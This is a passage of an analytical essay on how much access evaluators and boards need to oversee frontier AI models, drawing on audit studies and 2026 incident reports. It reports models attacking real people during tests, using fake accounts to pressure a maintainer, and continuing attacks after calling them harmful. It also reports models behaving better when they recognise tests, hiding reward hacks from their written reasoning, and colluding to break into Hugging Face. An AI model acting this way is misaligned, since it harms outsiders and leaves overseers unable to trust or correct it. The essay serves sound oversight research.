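If an attack fails in all ten test attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After a hundred failures, the rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who also made a hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

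Models also perform better when they are allowed longer attempts. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens on a task, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that performance was still improving at that limit, so the score was not the model's maximum. The score could still overstate the danger to a well-run company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

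Safeguards can completely hide one of a model's abilities. A tester who uses the public product may find that the model refuses or that a filter blocks its answer, and learn little about what the model could do for someone who got around both. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on how fast customers can send questions may leave testers with too few results to support a conclusion.

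Even the way testers question a model can change their estimates. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, could tell that a set of hacking exercises was a test of its conduct. The model raised the possibility in only 2% of runs while working on the exercises. When the researchers asked it an open question about their purpose, 45% of its answers identified a test of conduct. An open question invites guesses, so the second figure may be too high. But an overseer who saw only the first figure would have badly underestimated what the model could work out.

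### From a first score to an upper estimate

A board deciding on a release needs to know roughly the most that a capable attacker could get from the model. In an invented example, a model solves 2 of 20 hacking tasks on the first day of testing, and the tester reads the records of the 18 failures. The model refused in five, had a broken tool in four, ran out of tokens in three, and made real mistakes in the other six.

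The tester fixes the tool, raises the token limit and asks the company for a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, and the score rises to 7. Four of the six real mistakes turn out to happen because the model forgets what it found an hour earlier. The tester writes a program that keeps notes for the model and runs each task 20 times, and the score rises to 9. Then the tester trains the model further on similar tasks, and the score rises to 10. Charnock and colleagues say this kind of training gives a more reliable upper bound than prompting alone.

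The three rounds of work added five solved tasks, then two, then one, so the tester might reasonably conclude that an attacker with similar resources would solve no more than 12 or 13. This is still a judgement, since a cleverer method might solve more, but the tester can defend it by showing which obstacles the work removed and how little the last round added.

The company could have run the original 20 tasks itself and accurately reported that the model solved two. It could also have followed a longer list of instructions that included a higher token limit, repeated attempts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Much of this work is routine, and a company can do it as well as anyone. But nobody could have put the note-keeping program on the list, because nobody knew the model was forgetting things until somebody read the records of its failed attempts. The tester could send new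 instructions after each round for the company's staff to run, but would need the full records each time to decide what to ask for next, so the arrangement would amount to hands-on access with a delay.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that evaluators of dangerous capabilities might need. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it may be enough |
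|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs and outputs; written reasoning; earlier versions from training; a version that doesn't refuse; safety filters on or off | Sensitive topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; the company's assertions about its own tests; how well its filters work | At least 20 working days | Minor updates, or models that pose little systemic risk |
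| 2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model chooses words; the probabilities behind its outputs; the filters' responses | Deployment settings; a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 working days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| 3 | The model's internal computations; custom training objectives; direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | The largest jumps, when the release decision depends on the results, or when secure tools can protect the model |

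Even level 1 gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets. The tester in the example would have needed level 2 for the final round of training. Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide level 2 today.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is blurry because both suit big jumps in capability. Level 3 differs mainly in that a release depends on the evaluation. At a company that ties releases to test results, as OpenAI does, that could be true of most new frontier models. A strict reading would therefore make level 3 far more common than the paper seems to expect.

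In 2025 evaluators often fell short of level 1, mostly for lack of time. Apollo Research and AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, a quarter of the minimum in the table. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Evaluators also got little information. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but an assertion like that counts as level 1 information. Access to safeguards was better. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their filters, with details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators getting level 3 access to the internals of a closed model, though they could survey only public arrangements.

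Some evaluators had much more time in 2026. METR spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and AISI spent nearly three months investigating Mythos 5 after a test in July went wrong. AISI could read the model's full written reasoning and turn off its cyber filters, which is roughly level 1 access. But Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, so the investigation came too late to inform the decision to deploy it.

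### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

In the July test, AISI set AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected with the exercise. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

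In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had often described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so that it can continue without rereading everything. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a program inventing the responses so that nothing reached the real internet,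 or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications showing that a real person would be harmed, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but its conduct didn't change. With all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

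Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison, including models from OpenAI, frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all Anthropic's.

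Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found in its answers supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file that programmers commonly add to a project when they use an AI assistant. The study has weaknesses. In the replays, the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and they used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, to classify the results. They also had too little information about Mythos 5's training to say why it behaved this way.

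Still, the gap is large enough to matter for oversight. A company could ask its model these questions, find that it almost always answers correctly, and report this truthfully to its board, but the board would come away with a false picture of the model.

A second experiment shows that even a report on conduct can mislead. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% for Claude Opus 4.8. It was zero for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but for different reasons. In its written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so it might well attack where the obstacles were lower. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low as well, since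 it ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs before the exercise ended. (Opus 5.5's good result is also uncertain, because newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were being tested.)

AISI could easily publish all of these findings without revealing any weights, but producing them took people who could run the models, read the results and think of a new experiment.

### The case for leaving the tests to the company

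Those people can be the company's own staff, who already have access to the model, know it better than any visitor and can start testing months before release. Anthropic's staff examined the July transcripts themselves and, like AISI, found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

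Outside testing can also cause harm. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no system to monitor the test in real time. The agents began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and AISI discovered this on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual traffic. In four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during evaluations that a single outside partner had built, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet.

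Delay is another problem, because twenty working days is about a quarter of the estimated 110 days between a company's major releases. The model may change so much in that time that the evaluators' results no longer apply to the version customers get. Deeper access also means that a leak could reveal more. An attacker who got into an evaluator's account might find a version of the model that never refuses, along with notes on how to defeat the public version's safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

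Extra tests also become less useful as more are added. In the board example, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models let 20 dangerous models through for every 1,000 models tested. A second, fully independent test of the same quality would catch 16 of those 20 and raise 81 false alarms, reducing the total loss by 16 × 100 − 81 × 5 = 1,195. That leaves 4 dangerous models among the 733 that pass both tests. If a third such test flagged one of the 733, the chance that it was dangerous would be 4.2%, below the 4.8% at which the board would withhold it. The third test would therefore be worth nothing, because it would never change the decision. The second test may also be worth less than calculated here, because real tests are seldom fully independent and two teams that use the same methods tend to miss the same things.

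This is a good argument against having outsiders repeat the company's tests, but a weaker one against having them run different tests. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outsiders bring other methods and are less constrained by a company's commercial priorities. Company staff also overlook things. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. The company found that set only while gathering material to share with METR, when the incident was seven months old. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

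Outsiders may also interpret the same behaviour differently. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models attack less because of better training or because they detect that they are being evaluated. The answer affects how much to trust those models. A board that heard only from Anthropic might not learn of the disagreement.

On balance, it makes sense for company staff to run the routine tests and for outsiders to use their limited time on tests the staff have not tried. To choose these, they need to know what the staff did, which is one reason level 2 includes a detailed description of the company's test methods.

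### Who should test and who should decide

Anyone who signs a judgement about what a model can do, or how it behaves when nobody is asking it questions, should be able to run it. This includes the company's safety staff, outside evaluators and any regulator that issues its own findings. Internal auditors who check only whether staff followed the test procedure can mostly work from transcripts, though they should be able to rerun a few tests. None of these people needs to take a copy of the weights. AISI, for example, based its findings on the models' actions, answers and written reasoning.

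Directors don't need to run the model themselves. They don't have the weeks it takes to do it well, and they usually lack the skill. Doing it badly could be worse than not doing it. For example, a director who spent an afternoon questioning Mythos 5 about right and wrong would probably have come away reassured.

Directors can rely on testers instead, but they should know who pays the testers, who chose the tests, and whether the testers can bring a concern to the board without the managers' permission. They should also know what access the testers asked for and didn't get. A claim that a model can't do something deserves little weight if the testers never tested the model without its safeguards, or had no time to train it further. After July 2026, directors should also ask how the testers kept the model from reaching real people and who was watching while it ran.

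When a result is reassuring, the board should ask why the model failed or held back. The same score could mean that the model lacked the ability, refused, had a broken tool, or would have attacked if the attack had been easier. The board should see the testers' own account as well as the managers' summary, because the summary could easily omit a line that changes what the result means, such as "scores were still rising when our access ended".

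## Risks that call for access to a model's internals or training

Even testers with plenty of time and a model that never refuses can see only what the model does in their tests. Two models could respond identically to every test and still behave differently in real use. In that case, even careful testers could not report the difference, so the separation claim's second premise, that people with access can report the relevant facts, would fail. To find the difference, someone has to examine the models' internal computations or how the company trained them.

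### Models that pass the same tests

Suppose a company trains two models to write code and uses a program to grade their answers. One model learns to write good code, and the other learns to get high marks from the grader. Good code usually gets high marks, so the two behave alike until the grader makes a mistake that the second model can exploit. The second model has a hidden objective, an aim that its developers did not intend and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal.

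Models that recognise tests cause a related problem. For example, a model that misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, would misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. Running 1,000 tests would then turn up about 2 cases instead of 20, and running 10,000 would measure the 0.2% rate more precisely without revealing the 2% rate in real tasks.

A model's internals may reveal things that its behaviour does not. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. For example, researchers can collect activations from obvious tests and obvious real requests, and train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart. The probe can then pick out cases in which the model seems to have recognised a test but wrote nothing about it. Researchers can also steer the model by strengthening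 or weakening a pattern in its activations while it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Tlaie and Farrell, who complain that black-box testing mostly amounts to "asking a machine whether it is safe", describe other methods, including a search for hidden trigger phrases that measures how strongly small changes in the input affect the output.

Training data can show where a behaviour came from. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant, supplied by another company, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. Someone may have corrupted the model's training data, planted a false document among the files it consults, or inserted instructions into a conversation. The firm can check its own logs and files. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause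 from the assistant's behaviour. Only the model's developer can examine the training data and properly test whether it was corrupted.

### Auditing games

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective that the researchers had planted in a model. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that many companies use during training to score a model's answers in place of a person. One such error was giving extra marks to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these errors, and it began to exploit the rest as well, although it had only read about them. It seemed to have learned a general aim, to do whatever it believed reward models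 score highly, rather than a list of separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, studied the activations and tried to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages through an interface, and it failed to find the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game as a direct comparison of levels of access.

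The fourth team probably failed because an interface shows only a model's behavior, not its cause. A team might notice that the model puts chocolate in unsuitable recipes, and later notice something odd in the code it writes, but nothing in the outputs explains what the two have in common. The training documents described the common cause explicitly. A team with access to the model's activations could find those documents, because some of the patterns that appear when the model adds chocolate also appear when it reads about the errors of reward models.

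Results from four teams are weak evidence, though. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail for other reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only the interface. The three successful teams had both weights and training data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. All four teams also studied the same model, whose training data happened to contain documents explaining its aim. If an objective arose by accident, the training data probably wouldn't explain it.

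A later study, *AuditBench* (2026), measured how often an AI agent could uncover hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, in 56 language models using different tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box ones, especially tools that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent, perhaps partly because it used them badly. Human experts might learn more from the same activations.

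*AuditBench* also found that the training method strongly affected how easily the agent could uncover a behaviour. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. Extra training against confessing made the audit harder. The 2025 model learned partly from documents, so that game may make hidden objectives look easier to find than they usually are.

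### How much access is worth

Auditing games usually compare a few teams or tools. Goyal and colleagues instead varied an auditor's access, data and compute together and tested every combination. Their auditor was a probe. Access was how much of the audited model the probe could see, data was how many queries it could learn from, and compute was how large it was. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the probabilities behind the answer, and then the activations of one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers trained and tested the probe 64 times for each combination, to separate real effects from luck.

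They applied this method to three kinds of audit. The first measured how differently a model treats two groups of people. The second checked whether a developer had given the auditor the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different question. The third checked whether a language model was lying.

For the second and third audits, the researchers measured success by AUROC. In the lie audit, for example, the probe scores how likely each reply is to be a lie. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.50, and a probe that always ranks lies above honest replies gets 1.00. For the fairness audit, they measured the average error in the probe's estimate.

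| Audit | Models audited | Gain from more access | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Useful up to about 100 queries per model |
| Lies | Four language models | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first visible layer, then by at most 0.01 per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal layers, or 0.06 with them |

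The fairness audit estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for the two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, for example, the gap is 0.15. An auditor can calculate this from the outputs alone, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. A company could therefore refuse to show its model's internals and still allow a good fairness audit, as long as it permitted plenty of queries. A larger probe also reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10.

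Queries could not replace access to the model's internals when the developer substituted answers. Suppose an auditor asks how a model would treat a loan applicant it would reject, and the developer instead reports the model's answer for a similar applicant it would approve. The auditor can't tell from a "yes" which applicant produced it. With final answers alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, however much data or compute it had. The score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last layer added 0.06, and the first layer added another 0.05. The first layer is nearest the input and probably keeps more detail about the applicant. In this case, access to the internals helps an auditor check the developer as well as the model, because faking many layers of activations would be much harder than changing one answer.

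The lie audit used open-weight models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the main test, instructions told a model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.90. It reached a slightly higher 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts. Access helped more on some models than on others. The text of the replies alone gave 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Mistral was also the only model on which extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

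These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie the probes had not been trained on. In one kind, a model denied knowing something because the user had said they meant harm. In another, it chose a different answer under similar pressure, and in a third, it claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On the second kind, the probes did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More transcripts usually made the scores on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

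The drop in AUROC could leave most lies undetected. Suppose an auditor tolerates false alarms on 5% of honest replies, and the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would then catch about 95% of lies, and one with 0.67 would catch about 15%. If only one reply in a hundred were a lie, even the better probe would raise about five false alarms for each lie it caught.

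The experiment is strong evidence that more access is not always better. Access added little to the fairness audit. In the lie audit, nearly all the benefit came from one layer, so a company could provide most of that benefit by exposing only that layer. For one new kind of lie, adding internal layers made detection modestly worse than using word probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could negotiate all the terms of an audit together, with auditors getting more queries in exchange for less access, but their results show that this trade is not possible in some audits.

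However, the results are weaker evidence about hidden objectives. A probe learns from examples that someone has already labelled as lies, and nobody has labelled examples of an undiscovered objective. The experiment went no further than access to activations, so it did not test whether weights or training data help. A better method than these probes might also get better results from the same access.

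### Apollo Research's argument for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can no longer judge some risks without seeing a model's internals. Apollo, which tests models for deception, published the piece in May with AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits. It is mainly concerned with loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain it. The argument has five steps:

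1. Recent models sometimes recognise that they are in a test.
2. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.
3. Its chain of thought may not mention that it has recognised the test.
4. People with access to its internals can detect this recognition and suppress it.
5. Companies can give outside evaluators such access without losing their secrets.

Few people dispute that models recognise tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all reported models that speculated in writing about being in one.

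The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is good but narrow. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counted its covert actions, in which it deliberately withholds or distorts information. When the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two results agree, which makes a fluke less likely, but they concern one model that is now old. A model may also react to edited reasoning in ways that have little to do with tests. An ordinary customer could not run this experiment, because it requires changing what the model has already written.

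Apollo Research cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview to show that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, but probes and a tool that turns activations into words found signs of recognition in 6.5%. A newer version of that kind of tool found signs of recognition 16% of the time when the model had mentioned nothing. These tools can be wrong, and they are hard to check when people doubt the model's own account. The figures support Apollo's claim that some recognition doesn't appear in chains of thought. Apollo also advises that evaluators must assume that models always recognise tests and that this always affects the results, which the figures support only as a deliberately cautious rule.

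A model may leave something out of its chain of thought without trying to, which weakens the objection that models are not very good at hiding what they think. In support of that objection, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that leading models had little ability to change how they reason in writing when told to. A model that can't control its chain of thought can't easily keep a suspicion out of it. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined cases where a model used a hint that researchers had slipped into a question, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of them.

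The objection is also getting weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. It concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. Some models may already be exceptions to the March result. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its chain of thought, which nobody knew when it was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

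Apollo's weakest claim is that access to internals solves the problem. When Anthropic weakened the patterns associated with test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This would be expected if recognising tests had made the models behave better, but weakening these patterns can also disturb other parts of a model's processing. A fair comparison would weaken unrelated patterns by the same amount and check whether misbehaviour rises as much. Apollo also says that training can't suppress signals in the activations as easily as it can change outputs. That may be true, but the poor results on new kinds of lie show that an auditor with access to the activations can still miss deception.

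Even if internals are worth examining, outsiders may not need to be the ones who examine them. Most of Apollo's examples of white-box work come from Anthropic's own staff, who published their findings without giving readers any activations. Under the separation claim, this is how it should work. But a reader can't tell from the published figure whether the probes were any good, or what an evaluator with a different suspicion would have looked for.

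Apollo's most practical proposal is access parity. If a company's own testers used a kind of access, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. The company will already have built the tools, and it can hardly argue that they are useless. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes this proposal easier to defend, because its description of adequate access for in-house evaluators includes activations where appropriate. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since deeper access would help its own work. It also leaves most of the security problem to future research, suggesting only that sensitive tests could be run in isolated environments. But an evaluator could run probes and steer a model on the company's own computers.

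### When a training secret changes the decision

Most algorithmic secrets make a model cheaper to train or more capable, and an overseer can judge the finished model without knowing them. A secret matters to an overseer's decision when it changes how they should interpret other evidence. That is why METR asked Anthropic whether training had penalised a model for writing about misbehaviour.

One example comes from *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa's October account of Google's safety work on its newest model. In one training run, a penalty meant to stop reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less common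 in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. An overseer who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Because of the error, even a program that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have caught only 63.6% of all shortcuts at the end, down from 88.8% at the start.

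In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any model Google sells, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized run.

#### Would a yes-or-no answer have been enough?

An overseer could ask whether any part of training had rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. If Google answered yes, the overseer would know not to rely on the chain of thought, and Google would have revealed almost nothing about how it trains its models. When a company knows the answer, this strongly supports the separation claim, because the overseer can learn the decisive fact about a secret process without learning the secret itself.

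This penalty was an accident, so before anyone at Google noticed it, an honest employee would have answered no. Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure was similarly mistaken. To find such an error, someone has to read the code that calculates the reward, check which parts of the model's text that code receives, and compare samples of reasoning from early and late in training. That requires access to a sensitive asset, but only to a small part of it.

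A simple yes would also leave out how much damage the penalty did. The penalty might have affected one short run or most of the training, and the share of silent shortcuts might have risen by one percentage point or by 25. Google's four figures show the size of that increase, and a rival could learn very little from them. Even a truthful no can be misleading, because OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their reasoning. A model may therefore become harder to monitor even if no one penalised its chain of thought.

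A more useful request would therefore be for the company to report how often the model takes shortcuts, how often it mentions them, and how both figures changed during training. To do this, the company needs a way to recognise shortcuts without reading the model's reasoning, such as inspecting the finished code. An auditor would then need enough access to check the company's counts.

#### Whether architecture matters in the same way

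A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, and companies usually keep the details secret. In September 2026 *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique called recurrent depth. In an ordinary model, each piece of text passes through every layer once. A model with recurrent depth sends it through some of the layers several times, so it can do more thinking before writing anything down. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the technique appeals to companies because they can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. But the model then has less need for the written notes that people monitor.

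Some safety researchers were alarmed. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt thought it might be the worst setback for AI safety so far, if the report was accurate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If one company gains an advantage this way, others may go further, until models do nearly all their reasoning out of sight.

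Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He replied that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", meaning that it could do at most about twice as much reasoning in one step as that 2023 model. This addressed the main fear without revealing the design. If he is right, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems.

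However, outsiders could not check the figure. They also did not know what twice GPT-4's depth was, because OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had left out the model's architecture. Nor did the figure measure how much harmful planning a model can fit into one step, since a newer model may make far better use of the same depth than GPT-4 did. The size of the change did not matter to people who objected to any move in this direction.

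Unlike a misplaced penalty, recurrence has an effect that evaluators can test for without seeing the model's design, by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning and measuring how hard a problem it can still solve. OpenAI used two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor: its ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what it writes. Some architecture changes increased the ability to reason without writing. Lower perplexity, a measure closely tied to the pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November, also increased it, which fits Pachocki's view that monitoring may get harder even if the architecture doesn't change. An overseer who asked only about recurrence could therefore miss a model that had become hard to monitor because it got better at prediction.

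An overseer can still use knowledge of the architecture to decide which tests to demand and how much to worry about the next model. A company that has started to use loops can add more of them, and a director might want to approve that decision before the training run begins, when there is no model to test. To do so, the director needs to know whether the design lets the model do more of its reasoning unseen, by roughly how much, and whether the company has set a limit. These facts would not let a competitor build Astra, though a competitor would benefit commercially from knowing that the loops work.

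Overseers have some ways to get this information without leaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a long chapter on monitorability, with tests of whether the model can evade monitors and an outside evaluation by AISI. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the European Commission's AI Office, so at least one regulator can ask about a design the company won't describe in public.

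## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Overseers rarely get to compare a company's account of an event with the raw records. They had a chance to do so after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and three outside investigators who had read the models' reasoning published separate reports on the same day, and we can use the two reports to test every premise of the separation claim.

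### A week without an incident record

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a program using one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each on its own task, and meant to keep them apart. Some found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the following days, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The attack reached the company's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

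Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alert on 19 July about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the tests, and the next day they found evidence connecting the agents to Hugging Face.

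No director could have read about the attack in an incident record that week, because nobody at OpenAI knew enough to write one. The second premise, that people with access can report the relevant facts, did not hold in this case. The first people to notice the attack worked at Hugging Face and had no access to the models.

OpenAI's technical report (August 2026) describes earlier warning signs that did leave records. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the same internal system. OpenAI closed that route and restarted the tests two days later.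 It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

A useful record of the June alert would have needed to include only that the agents were messaging one another, that nobody had authorised it, and that the test was still running. A director could have acted on those facts without seeing any weights or code. This supports the first premise, that a decision depends on a limited set of facts. The company had those facts, but they didn't reach anyone who understood what they meant.

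### What the investigators could see

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

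| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; over 70,000 messages and files from the board | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure; transcripts of the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Permission to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes |
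| Models | About $400,000 in credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters off | Use of the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of their work | Control over redactions, since OpenAI could remove anything not already public |

The transcripts fall between metadata and sensitive assets. A transcript records what an agent read, wrote and did, including its chain of thought, so a reader can find things that nobody thought to look for. Ordinary metadata, such as a test score or an approval, contains what someone chose in advance to record. A thief could not run the model from a transcript, but these transcripts contained attack methods, stolen credentials and reasoning that a rival could use for training.

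The fourth premise, that reports are much less dangerous to hold than the assets, is therefore weaker for logs than for a list of approvals. OpenAI reduced the risk by having the investigators analyse the logs on site. But they wrote much of their report elsewhere, so they sometimes could not go back to a transcript to check an anecdote.

### How the findings changed as the evidence grew

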